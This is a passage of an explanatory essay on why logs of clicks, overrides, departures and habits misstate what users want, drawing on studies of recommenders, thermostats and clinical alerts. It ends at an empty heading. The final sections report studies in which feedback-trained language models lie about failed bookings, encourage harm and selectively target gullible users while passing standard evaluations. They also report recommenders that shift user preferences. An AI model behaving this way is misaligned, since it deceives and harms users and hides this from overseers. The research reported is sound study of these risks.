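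Sometimes a company doesn't know that a customer has left. *Silent Abandonment in Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and Goldberg, 2023) studies people who leave a text chat with customer service without signaling it, which makes it hard to estimate how long customers are willing to wait. *What You Say Versus When You Say It* (Castellanos, Daw and Yom-Tov, 2026) therefore predicts the end of a conversation. Closing a chat too early can force the customer to get in touch again, while closing it too late wastes staff time.

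### The people who remain

Departures also distort the evidence from users who stay. Suppose that 60 of a service's 100 users rate it 8 out of 10 and 40 rate it 6, so the average is 7.2. A redesign then lowers the 40 users' opinion to 3, and they leave. The 60 who remain still rate it 8, so the average in the log rises to 8.0, although the average among the original 100 has fallen to 6.0. This is *survivorship bias*, the error of judging a whole group by the members who remain.

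Overrides can mislead in the same way. If each of the forty used to override the system twice a week and each of the sixty once, the average number of weekly overrides per person falls from 1.4 to 1.0 when the forty leave. The system appears to have learned what people want, but the average fell only because the people who overrode it more often left. Any further training will use data from the sixty, which contain no evidence about what the others would have preferred.

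A company can reduce this problem by giving the redesign to a randomly chosen half of its users and then comparing everyone it originally put in each half, including those who have left. It still won't know what the leavers think. If the forty could hold any opinion from 0 to 10, the average for all 100 could be anywhere from 4.8 to 8.8. But the company can compare the 40% who left one group with the share who left the other.

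New users can create a similar illusion. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Messages across the whole service became about 50% more complex in six months, but individual users' messages became only 6% to 10% more complex. Most of the change came from newcomers who wrote differently from earlier users. People who became frequent users also behaved differently from the start. Differences between experienced users and beginners may therefore reflect who stays rather than what people learn. This is another reason to be cautious about the Claude Code comparisons in the previous section.

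### Learning about someone who may leave

The risk of losing users also limits how much a system can experiment. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) analyses a recommender that is given what different types of people like, but not which type the current user is. The user keeps receiving recommendations until she dislikes one, then leaves. The goal is to maximise the average number of likes.

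The example has two equally common types of user, A and B, and two categories of content. A user who likes a category with probability $p$ each time it is shown gives an average of $p/(1-p)$ likes before leaving.

| Category | Chance that A likes it | Chance that B likes it | Average likes if the system always recommends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 79% | 81% | 4.01 |
| Risky | 95% | 10% | 9.55 |

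The safe category is more likely to please a random user, with an 80% chance compared with 52.5%. But the risky one gets more than twice as many likes overall, because type A users give it an average of 19 each. Type B users give an average of 0.11 likes instead of 4.26, and nine in ten of them leave after the first recommendation. The best policy for the average user therefore fails the type B half almost completely. It also produces survivorship bias, because a user who likes the first recommendation has a 90% chance of being type A.

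The risk is worthwhile here only because type A users are so enthusiastic. If they liked the risky category 85% of the time instead of 95%, always recommending it would earn an average of 2.89 likes, and the safe category would be better. The general formula shows why:

$$V(b) = p_k(b)\,\big(1 + V(b')\big)$$

Here $b$ is the system's belief about the user's type, $p_k(b)$ is the chance that she likes category $k$, and $b'$ is the updated belief if she does. $V$ is the expected number of likes from that point on. The chance of a like multiplies everything that follows, so a risky recommendation endangers all her future likes as well as the next one. A dislike would reveal a lot about her, but she leaves when it happens, so the system can't use the information to help her.

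Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that, if all the probabilities in such a table are different, the best policy eventually stops experimenting and recommends only one category. In their simulations, the early recommendations matter most, both for getting likes and for learning what the user prefers.

Most real users will tolerate a few bad suggestions, so the model probably overestimates the risk of each experiment. It also assumes that people leave only because they disliked something. A real system built on this assumption would be too cautious, and might avoid suggestions that people had seen just before leaving for an unrelated reason, such as going to bed.

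### Does coming back show a preference?

If leaving is ambiguous, companies can look at who returns. Hwang and colleagues did this by checking their search measure against the number of sessions per user. The two measures agreed in seven of twelve experiments, disagreed in one, and gave no clear result in the other four.

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta (2026) asked users of a large social media platform, immediately after a recommended video, how likely they were to come back to the platform for more posts like that one. The question appeared at random, even after videos that people had skipped, and drew 63,708 responses from 18 countries. In separate surveys, the researchers asked whether a video had been worth the user's time or matched their interests.

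The researchers then predicted who would watch more than a minimal amount of video the next day. Their basic model already used 28 days of past activity, the current day's activity, and signals such as likes and comments.

| Information used | Accuracy for all users | Accuracy for users with little recorded activity |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Basic model and intention to return | 83.0% | 76.0% |
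| Basic model and "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Basic model and match with interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning improved the predictions significantly. People's answers to it also influenced the predictions more than likes, shares or comments did, but less than activity on the same day did.

Bakhshi and colleagues next trained a model to predict these answers for videos without a survey, and used its predictions to adjust video rankings. In a 14-day experiment, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large. Use of "Not Interested" fell by 2.6%.

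None of this proves that people return because they value what they see. Someone who opens the app every morning out of habit could truthfully answer "very likely" after almost any video. But the question improved AUC, the ranking measure described earlier, by 0.070 for users with little recorded activity, compared with 0.030 for users overall. Those users have probably had less chance to form a habit, which suggests that habit isn't the whole explanation.

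More worryingly, her answer to "worth your time" didn't help to predict whether she would return, even though that question is closer to what a person would choose on reflection. This may be because one video is too small a part of her experience. People's answers to the two questions also tended to agree, with a correlation of 0.63. But where they differ, a company that ranks videos by intention to return could favour ones that bring people back without seeming worth their time. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't establish any longer-term benefit to users.

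People may also return after a bad experience. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, analysed 10,536 messages from 36 students. Signs of strain, such as frustration and reworded requests, predicted that a student would use ChatGPT less, but apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor of greater use. The researchers suggest that students find it rewarding when ChatGPT admits a mistake and corrects it. Alternatively, ChatGPT may apologise mainly to students who complain, and those students may already intend to keep using it.

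### Turning off one feature

When someone turns off a feature but keeps the product, many of the usual explanations for leaving, such as moving house or losing interest in the product, don't apply. Nest owners who switched off the learning features still wanted a thermostat. Someone who disables automatic changes also doesn't want them to continue, so this is better evidence of future preferences than an override, especially if the switch was hard to find.

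A user who turns off a thermostat's automatic schedule may dislike the temperatures it set, or may dislike having them set for her at all. Her next settings can help distinguish these reasons. If she programs almost the same schedule by hand, she probably wanted control. If she programs a very different one, the automatic temperatures probably didn't suit her.

Leaving a feature on is weaker evidence than turning it off, because many people never find the switch. It is stronger evidence when someone has shown they know how to intervene, as some people in the Ontario trial did by overriding the energy-saving feature.

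Once a user disables a feature, the system stops receiving their overrides and corrections of it. Suppose 1,000 people receive a feature that half of them dislike, and 300 of those 500 turn it off. Among the 700 who still have it on, 71% like it, although the feature hasn't improved.

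## When does behaviour reflect habit or convenience instead of preference?

Many of the behaviours in earlier sections, such as leaving a thermostat schedule untouched or visiting an app daily, could come from habit or convenience as easily as from preference. Researchers have tried to separate these causes with mathematical models, experiments that change people's habits, and expert reviews of individual overrides.

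### Why more use can mean less benefit

A guest at a party eats almost a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host could conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, although she may be hoping he takes it away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model in which two selves share control of a person scrolling through a feed. The reflective self weighs costs and benefits, while the impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen.

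Each item gives the reflective self an average value of $v$, but watching it uses time that would have been worth $W$ elsewhere. After each item there is a probability $q$ that she still wants more. Otherwise she has had enough, and further items are worth nothing to her. The impulsive self finds each item tempting with probability $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its *moreishness*. After a tempting item she goes straight on to the next one, and the reflective self gets a chance to leave only after an item that isn't tempting. The average number of items per visit and the average benefit are

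$$\text{items} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{benefit} = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In each formula, the first term covers the items she wanted and the second covers those she watched after she'd had enough. Suppose $W$ is 1, $v$ is 1.5 and $q$ is 0.9, so she wants ten items on average.

| Moreishness $p$ | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
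| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | None, because she stops visiting | 0 (a visit would cost her 4) |

If a service tests increasingly moreish content, visits will get longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users. They prove that, when only moreishness varies, the level of moreishness that produces the longest visits gives the user no benefit.

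The service could also have reached 14 items by making the content interesting for longer (raising $q$ to about 0.93). Her benefit would then be 7 instead of 1. We can't tell from the length of her visits which of the two happened.

Moreish content isn't always bad for her, because tempting items may also be better. If $v$ rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 increase in $p$, her benefit rises from 5 when nothing tempts her to a peak of 6 when $p$ is 0.5. It then falls as $p$ increases further, and her visits are longest, at nearly 19 items, when the benefit reaches zero.

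The service in this model is run solely to help its users, with no profit motive, so the harm comes entirely from treating time spent as a measure of benefit. But the model assumes that the reflective self's wishes are the person's real ones and that she can accurately judge what an average visit is worth. A user who overestimates that value would keep returning after the visits had begun to do her more harm than good, so the service would never have her departure as a sign of the problem.

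### Timing, and one trusted signal

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose using return visits to separate the two selves. They assume that a tempting session makes someone likely to come back soon but that the effect fades quickly, while a useful session has a longer effect. They represent this with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones. The rate of visits at time $t$ is

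$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t}\Big[a_1 b_1 e^{-b_1 (t - t')} + a_2 b_2 e^{-b_2 (t - t')}\Big]$$

Here $\mu$ is the rate at which she would visit anyway, and the sum runs over her past sessions at times $t'$. Each session eventually causes $a_1$ extra visits through impulse and $a_2$ through benefit, and both numbers depend on what she saw in that session. The two effects fade at rates $b_1$ and $b_2$.

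In most of the experiments, $b_1$ is 4 and $b_2$ is 1. If the unit of time is a day, 98% of the extra visits caused by impulse come within a day, compared with 63% of those caused by benefit. If two sessions led to equally many extra visits, the system would attribute more benefit to the one whose effect lasted longer. From many sessions, it estimates which kinds of content tempt the user and which benefit her, then recommends the kinds that benefit her.

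Agarwal and colleagues prove that the two effects can be separated under certain conditions, and show that their method works on synthetic data. When they gave the two effects the same speed, the estimates of what tempted and what benefited the user became very poor. The method also needs a lot of data. One experiment used 1,024 records of 1,000 sessions each, about as many sessions as a person would produce in 280 years by opening an app ten times a day. Fewer might be enough, but a person's tastes would change long before she had produced even a small part of that.

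The method also assumes that the system already knows each item's features, and it doesn't account for long-term addiction. This omission matters most, because someone who returns every day for years out of habit would look like someone who benefits.

Milli's thesis takes an approach that doesn't depend on timing. Milli picks one rare but strong signal, such as a click on "don't show me this", and assumes that people who give it mean it. The system then learns how likes, clicks and replies relate to that signal, and uses them to estimate what a person values. Milli's team applied this to millions of Twitter users. But the estimates will be wrong for everyone else if the people who click "don't show me this" use likes and replies differently.

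### What it takes to steer an algorithm

These methods rely on the system to separate the two selves. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how far a user could do this herself. In one example, a listener wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Her reflective self decides whether to accept what the service suggests. If she accepts, her impulsive self decides how long she listens, and she listens longer to the singer than to calm music. The service is designed to maximise listening time, so it suggests the singer.

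She could refuse, so that the service learns what she wants, but then she gets nothing from that suggestion. Suppose the calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8. A refusal costs 8 now and gains 2 on each later occasion, so it takes four later occasions to pay off. Counting the present one, she has to look at least five suggestions ahead. In general, she must look further ahead than

$$\frac{r_{\text{calm}}}{r_{\text{calm}} - r_{\text{singer}}}$$

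where $r$ is what each kind of music is worth to her. If the singer were worth 9, she would have to look ten suggestions ahead. A less patient listener accepts the singer every time, and her log is the same as that of someone who really wants the singer while working.

A button for showing disinterest makes steering easier, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. Suppose she loses 1 point by pressing it, and she listens to the singer for twice as long as to calm music. She can then press the button and still accept the singer almost half the time, which keeps about 4 of the 8 points. She now loses 5 points by steering instead of 8, and has to look only 3.5 suggestions ahead. In this example the advantage disappears if she loses 4 or more points by pressing the button, so a button three menus deep may not help.

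The formula applies when the singer is popular enough with other listeners that the service suggests her by default. Shirali also assumes that users know what each option is worth to them and that the service has learned how each type of user behaves. Real users know less, so their burden is probably heavier. TikTok's "Not Interested" button steered the cloned accounts described earlier more strongly than skipping did, but pressing it took those accounts no effort.

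### Paying people to put the phone down

None of these models shows how much behaviour is habitual. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes an experiment that measured this. In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook adverts and installed an app on their phones to record how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

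To measure habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. These people cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. Both groups had the same apps, so the lasting difference must have come from the three weeks of lower use. Those weeks may have weakened the habit, or people may have discovered something they preferred doing.

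The researchers measured self-control by giving another randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. The tool was optional, but 89% used it, and the group's app use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Someone who already used the apps as much as she wanted would have no reason to pay for a limit.

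Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems made worse by habit caused 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%, so a recommender that discounted everyone's viewing by a third would be wrong about many people.

The 31% figure depends more on the model than the other figures do. The limit tool cut use by less than half of the 48 minutes, perhaps because people set loose limits or extended them. The researchers also helped people choose limits that matched their stated ideal, and they acknowledge that the tool alone would have had a smaller effect. Participants weren't representative of American adults, although adjusting for this raised the estimate.

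Participants also consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps. This conflicts with the assumption in Kleinberg and colleagues' model that the reflective self can judge what a visit will involve, and suggests that people could overuse an app for a long time before quitting. The persistence of the payment's effect is also a problem for Agarwal and colleagues' method. If tempting sessions build a habit that lasts for weeks, their effects don't fade quickly, and the method would count some of them as benefit.

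Later field studies have focused on whether people feel better when they use social media less. Allcott and colleagues report that in a 2025 study, giving up Facebook or Instagram for five weeks improved an index of well-being by about 0.05 standard deviations, which is very small. The payments in the 2020 experiment improved well-being by 0.09, mostly because people could concentrate better.

### When doctors dismiss alerts

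Experts can check whether some overrides in hospitals were right, which nobody can do for a listener's decision to skip a song. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the computer may show an alert that it could harm the patient's kidneys or interact with another medicine. The doctor can usually dismiss the alert and prescribe the drug anyway, and a reviewer can later compare that decision with the patient's record.

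Doctors override most medication alerts. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (2020) reports that doctors in an emergency department overrode 64% of 102,887 alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors in a large teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions. A 2018 review, *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, cites a study of two medical centres where the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

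High override rates can result from very different decisions. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014) covers 4,120 alerts about drugs and kidney function, of which prescribers overrode 78%. Reviewers examined 289 of those overrides and judged only 29% appropriate. By contrast, pharmacists who reviewed overrides in the teaching hospital recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. A pharmacist may let a doubtful prescription pass, so the other 96.8% weren't necessarily good decisions. Even so, a system that learned from the override rates alone would treat both sets of alerts as mostly useless. That seems to have been roughly true of the interaction alerts but false of the kidney alerts.

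One explanation for bad overrides is *alert fatigue*, in which doctors respond less to an alert the more often they see it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false alarms can make dismissal automatic, so that doctors miss the alerts that matter. In the kidney study, prescribers who had received more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with 70% for the rest. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (2020) followed one hospital for 18 months and found that override rates rose more among doctors who received more alerts. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) used the logs of 1,152 physicians to link dismissals of one alert to the strength of each physician's habit.

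Doctors who see many alerts may also differ in other ways, such as knowing the drugs better. But if dismissal has become automatic, the system can learn almost nothing from it. Suppose one alert in ten matters. A doctor who reads the alerts dismisses 95% of the unimportant ones and 20% of the important ones, so 98% of the alerts she dismisses are unimportant. Her colleague, who doesn't read them, dismisses 95% of both kinds, so 90% of the alerts he dismisses are unimportant, the same share as among all alerts. Their override rates look similar, at 87.5% and 95%.

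Doctors also appear to keep paying some attention to alerts. In the emergency department, they overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill, a difference that purely automatic dismissal wouldn't produce. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports that doctors overrode just 37% of alerts that appear only when a patient's genes affect how the body handles certain painkillers. The published counts show that they overrode 60% of these alerts when the patient had a record of taking such painkillers before, but only about 4% otherwise. They may have known that the patient tolerated the drug, which is a good reason to override, or they may have been renewing an old prescription without much thought.

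Other overrides only postpone a decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) studied an alert that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times, and in 88% of these cases they said they would first measure the blood pressure again, check the patient's chart or talk to the patient. Acceptances can mislead too. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) found that many doctors who seemed to accept an alert then entered the same order again.

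Users sometimes dismiss an alert because the alert itself is faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) gives the example of a reminder to check a patient's medicines that appears when a physician opens the form before the pharmacist has finished with it. Dismissing this reminder is sensible, even if doing so becomes a habit.

The effort of overriding matters too, as in the thermostat example with the easy dial and the awkward app. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a hospital's mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, its warnings stopped 54%, and its reminders stopped 1%. The hospital used reminders for less serious problems, so some of this difference reflects good judgement by prescribers. But if an alert takes no effort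 to ignore, people will probably often dismiss it without thinking.

### Users who act to train the system

People sometimes skip or click deliberately, rather than out of habit, to train a feed. In Li and colleagues' interviews with 34 users of Chinese platforms, people did this mainly to get more varied or more relevant recommendations. They used buttons such as "Not interested" mostly to remove unsuitable content or improve relevance. When they just wanted to watch something, they gave little thought to what the app would learn.

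Such skips can be better evidence of taste than ordinary ones, but they can also mean the opposite of what they suggest. Li and colleagues open with the example of a student who is tired of her repetitive feed and skips the kind of videos she normally enjoys, hoping for something different. An app that took her skips as dislike would be wrong about her taste, though it might still give her the variety she wanted.

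People also act to change what others see. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 had deliberately engaged with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. Readers on TikTok, for example, have organised campaigns to promote authors from marginalised groups. The researchers used data from the book site Goodreads to simulate such a campaign, in which 80% of mainstream readers added niche books to their records. Recommendations improved a lot for the readers who wanted those books, and the system's overall accuracy barely changed. However, each campaigner's record then included books added to benefit other readers.

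Milli proves that when a person and a system share a goal, it is riskier for the system to assume the person is teaching it than to assume they are just choosing what they want. A system that assumes they are just choosing will still do reasonably well if they are in fact teaching, but one that assumes they are teaching may read lessons into choices that weren't meant to teach anything. Experiments with human data supported this. The proof doesn't cover cases where the goals differ, such as a service designed to keep people listening for longer than they want to.

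### Is it paternalistic to discount habits?

A person may have good reasons for a habit. Someone who orders the same lunch every day avoids having to decide, and may value that more than a slightly better lunch. Allcott and colleagues accept that habit formation alone need not make anyone worse off, since it can reflect learning or an investment with later benefits. People also want to save effort. The definition of preference used here sets effort aside, but people still have to make that effort, so a system that ignored it would serve them badly.

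Overuse also doesn't show that a product is bad for people. In the 2020 experiment, 42% of participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost each person $4.62 over three weeks, or less than 30 cents per excess hour. They put the total for American social media users at about $20 billion a year, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. These figures rest on simplifying assumptions, but they suggest that many people overuse something they value.

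A more basic objection is that somebody has to decide which behaviour to discount. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, a designer must decide which videos are chips and which are salad, and may classify videos she finds vulgar as chips. The researchers note that people differ in what they find hard to resist. Infante and colleagues' criticism of the "inner rational agent" also applies, because the model assumes that the reflective self is the real one. A person's calm plans can also be mistaken. She may set a strict limit because she thinks she ought to read more, and then enjoy her evenings less.

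This argument is strong against a system that guesses which of a user's habits are bad, but much weaker against one that acts on limits she has set herself, as most people in the experiment did when they had the chance. Those limits still need some flexibility, because people may abandon a tool that locks them into a choice they regret. Some participants had to wait two, five or twenty minutes before they could extend a limit. The wait is meant to let a passing temptation fade while still allowing someone with a real need to carry on.

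A system can also hold back when it doubts a recommendation is worth the user's effort. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* proposes recommending an outing only if the user's probable enjoyment outweighs the time and money it takes to get there. Otherwise the system suggests nothing, or offers a safer option nearby. This leaves more of the choice to the user, but the system still has to estimate what she enjoys from her past choices, and the method has been tested only on simulated travellers.

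### Signs of habit and signs of preference

The studies suggest several things a system could look for before deciding how to read a repeated act.

| What to look at | Points to habit or convenience | Points to preference |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | She switches as soon as the alternative becomes slightly easier | She keeps choosing it when the alternatives are just as easy |
| Stakes | She dismisses serious and trivial warnings equally often | She dismisses fewer of the serious ones |
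| Breaks | Her use stays lower after a holiday or a lost phone | Her use returns to its old level |
| Limits | She sets limits on her own use and keeps them | She knows how to set limits and doesn't want any |
| Return visits | Most come soon after the last visit | Many come after a gap of days |
| Next act | She re-enters what she has just accepted changing, or undoes what she has just done | Her later choices fit the first one |

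Each sign used to tell habit from preference has other explanations. If a user quickly returns to old levels of use after a holiday, the cause could be a craving, and lower use could mean that the user found a better app while away. Speed is also a poor guide, because a person may skip a video in half a second out of habit, out of dislike, or to change what the app recommends. The effort test is among the more useful ones, because a company can make the alternative easier for a randomly chosen group of users and see how many switch.

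## When has the system caused the behaviour it learns from?

Some of the behaviour in a log exists only because of what the system did earlier. In this *feedback loop*, the system's output affects what people do, the log records what they do, and the system learns from the log. This can happen in four ways.

| Route | Example | What an engineer might conclude | How it can happen without a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
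| Limiting what users see | A music service offers mostly rock, so a listener plays mostly rock | She prefers rock | The service ranks genres by past plays |
| Making overrides harder | An update moves the temperature control three menus deep | People are happier with the temperature | The company tests several designs and keeps the one with the fewest overrides |
| Changing what users want | Months of celebrity news leave a reader more interested in celebrities | She has always liked celebrity news | The system earns more clicks once her interests have narrowed |
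| Winning approval without serving users | A chatbot praises a bad business plan and gets a thumbs-up | The advice was good | The company trains the chatbot on thumbs-up data |

People can do all of these with or without intending to. Hiding a control is the most likely to be deliberate, because people usually make the changes to an interface. The others can result from optimisation alone, so a company can't rule them out by checking that nobody planned them.

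### Fewer choices and harder overrides

Suppose a listener likes rock and jazz equally and plays half of whatever a service offers her. If it offers 90 rock songs and 10 jazz songs, she will play about 45 rock songs and 5 jazz songs. A system that counts plays will estimate that she likes rock nine times as much as jazz. If the service then offers only rock, she will have no jazz to play, so her later plays can't correct the estimate.

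A more awkward interface can hide dissatisfaction too. In the earlier thermostat example, replacing the easy dial with the awkward app would cut overrides by about two-thirds. But the average gap between the final setting and the user's ideal would rise from about 0.24 degrees to 1.25, because more people would put up with the cold.

In both cases the person's preferences stay the same and the log is an inaccurate record of them. When a system changes what someone wants, the log may match her new preferences, which makes the influence harder to detect.

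### How a system can gain by changing its users

Suppose the owners of a news recommender score it on how often it correctly predicts readers' clicks. It is right 90% of the time for half of its readers and 60% for the rest, so its overall accuracy is 75%. It could improve by learning more about the readers who are harder to predict. But its accuracy would also rise to 90% if those readers all left, or if they became as predictable as the others.

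*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when learning algorithms exploit this kind of opportunity. In one small test, a program could give up half a point at each step to gain a full point at the next. The researchers set it to maximise only its current reward, so it should never have given up the half point.

Ordinary training usually produced the intended behaviour. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the sacrifice. No copy had to plan ahead, because copies that tended to make the sacrifice were more likely to be benefiting from it when the training procedure compared scores, so they survived.

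Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which seeing an article raised a reader's interest in its topic, and readers used the service more if they liked the top article. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of readers changed faster too, and usually ended up as a single type. Because they built these shifts into the simulation, the experiment shows only that a training method can increase them, and doesn't estimate the size of the effect on real readers.

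The proposed remedy was to move each program to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that another program would benefit from any reward it gave up. This worked in the small test but not in the news simulation. The problem may be relevant to companies that run several recommenders for months and keep the one with the most engagement, because this is also a form of selection, even if the engineers designed each version only to predict the next click.

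### Estimating and penalising induced shifts

An *induced preference shift* is a change that a system's actions cause in what a user wants or appears to want. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to predict such shifts before releasing a recommender, and to train the recommender to avoid them.

1. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose. It estimates each user's preferences over time, using a choice rule much like the Boltzmann rule described earlier.
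2. They use the model to simulate how preferences would change under the new recommender.
3. They simulate the same users with a recommender that picks items at random. This is a rough substitute for having no recommender, and they call the resulting changes *natural preference shifts*.
4. They train the new recommender to choose items that score well under the user's current preferences, her initial ones and her simulated natural ones.

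If $r(u, x_t)$ is the value of the item chosen at time $t$ under preferences $u$, the recommender maximises the total over time of

$$r(u_t, x_t) + r(u_0, x_t) + r(u_t^{\text{random}}, x_t)$$

Suppose a viewer has watched conspiracy videos for weeks and now values another one at 8. She would have valued it at −2 at the start and at 0 after weeks of random videos, so its total score is 6. She values a documentary at 5 now and would have valued it at 4 in both other cases, so its total score is 13. An ordinary recommender would pick the conspiracy video, but this one picks the documentary.

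Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. The table shows the average total value of the chosen items according to each set of preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Plans ahead | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Plans ahead, trained on all three | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

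The recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement by moving users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable. Those choices had no value by the standard of the users' initial preferences. Training on all three sets of preferences largely prevented this, but reduced engagement by about 30% compared with the unrestricted version. The researchers describe the reduction as slight, though a company might refuse to accept it.

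Those figures use the simulator's true rules for how preferences change, which a real company wouldn't have. When the researchers estimated the rules from past choices instead, they still ranked the recommenders correctly. But they estimated the harmful one's sum at 7.2 when its true sum was 3.4, so a company relying on the estimate would have underestimated the damage.

The researchers also set up the simulation so that a recommender could gain by manipulating people. They cite earlier studies in which changing what people saw affected their behaviour, moods, beliefs and preferences, but say nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence real recommenders have on preferences.

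### Is there a neutral standard?

The method also penalises changes that people welcome. Someone who discovers jazz through a recommender and loves it has moved away from her initial preferences, and perhaps from those she would have developed if the recommender had played songs at random. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whose judgement should count in such cases.

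In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates being shown more of them at +100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him. Bob would want the system never to do this before his conversion, but always to do it afterwards.

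The researchers compare eight standards and find a fault in each.

| What the system tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Bob's preferences at each moment | It gains by converting him |
| His final preferences | Any influence that wins him over counts as good |
| His initial preferences | It holds him to views he might have outgrown |
| The preferences he would have had without the system | It can't help him improve on them |
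| His preferences at each moment, without influencing them | It may be unable to do anything useful |
| His preferences at the next step only | It may still choose clickbait that he later regrets |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Only what every possible Bob prefers to having no system | Doing nothing may be the only option |

Satisfying initial preferences can also make a person miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system designed to satisfy his initial preference would keep encouraging him anyway.

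Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing the story without changing the numbers can make the influence seem desirable. If Bob dreaded exercise and came to love it, many people would favour his later preferences.

The argument relies on small, invented examples and doesn't prove that no acceptable standard exists. The researchers are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another without settling the question. But the argument does show that the definition of preference used here isn't neutral. It excludes preferences that result from the system's steering, so it would discount the listener's love of jazz even if she is glad of it.

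### Training on users' approval

Some ways of influencing users are wrong by almost any standard, such as telling a customer her flight is booked when the booking has failed. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that language models can learn to do this from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The researchers mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. They collected conversations, trained the model towards highly rated answers and away from poorly rated ones, and repeated the process with the updated model.

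Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In conversations about personal problems, the model encouraged drug use, violence and theft when users wanted it to. It agreed with extreme political views. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks. In the booking task, it lied about failed bookings or tried to talk users out of the trip.

In another test, only 2% of the users with personal problems would reward harmful encouragement. The prompts described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give these users harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In further tests, it could target them even without being told they were gullible. A check of 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of including no vulnerable users. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity also failed to distinguish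 this model from the original.

The attempted fixes had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but made the model look better on the standard tests. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the model instead learned to discourage people from booking.

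No real users took part, and the researchers chose situations where they expected problems. The experiments show what training on approval can produce if some people reward harmful answers, but not how many real people would. Williams and colleagues argue that the risk is greater with users than with paid raters, because conversations contain information about the user that the model could exploit.

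### The GPT-4o rollback

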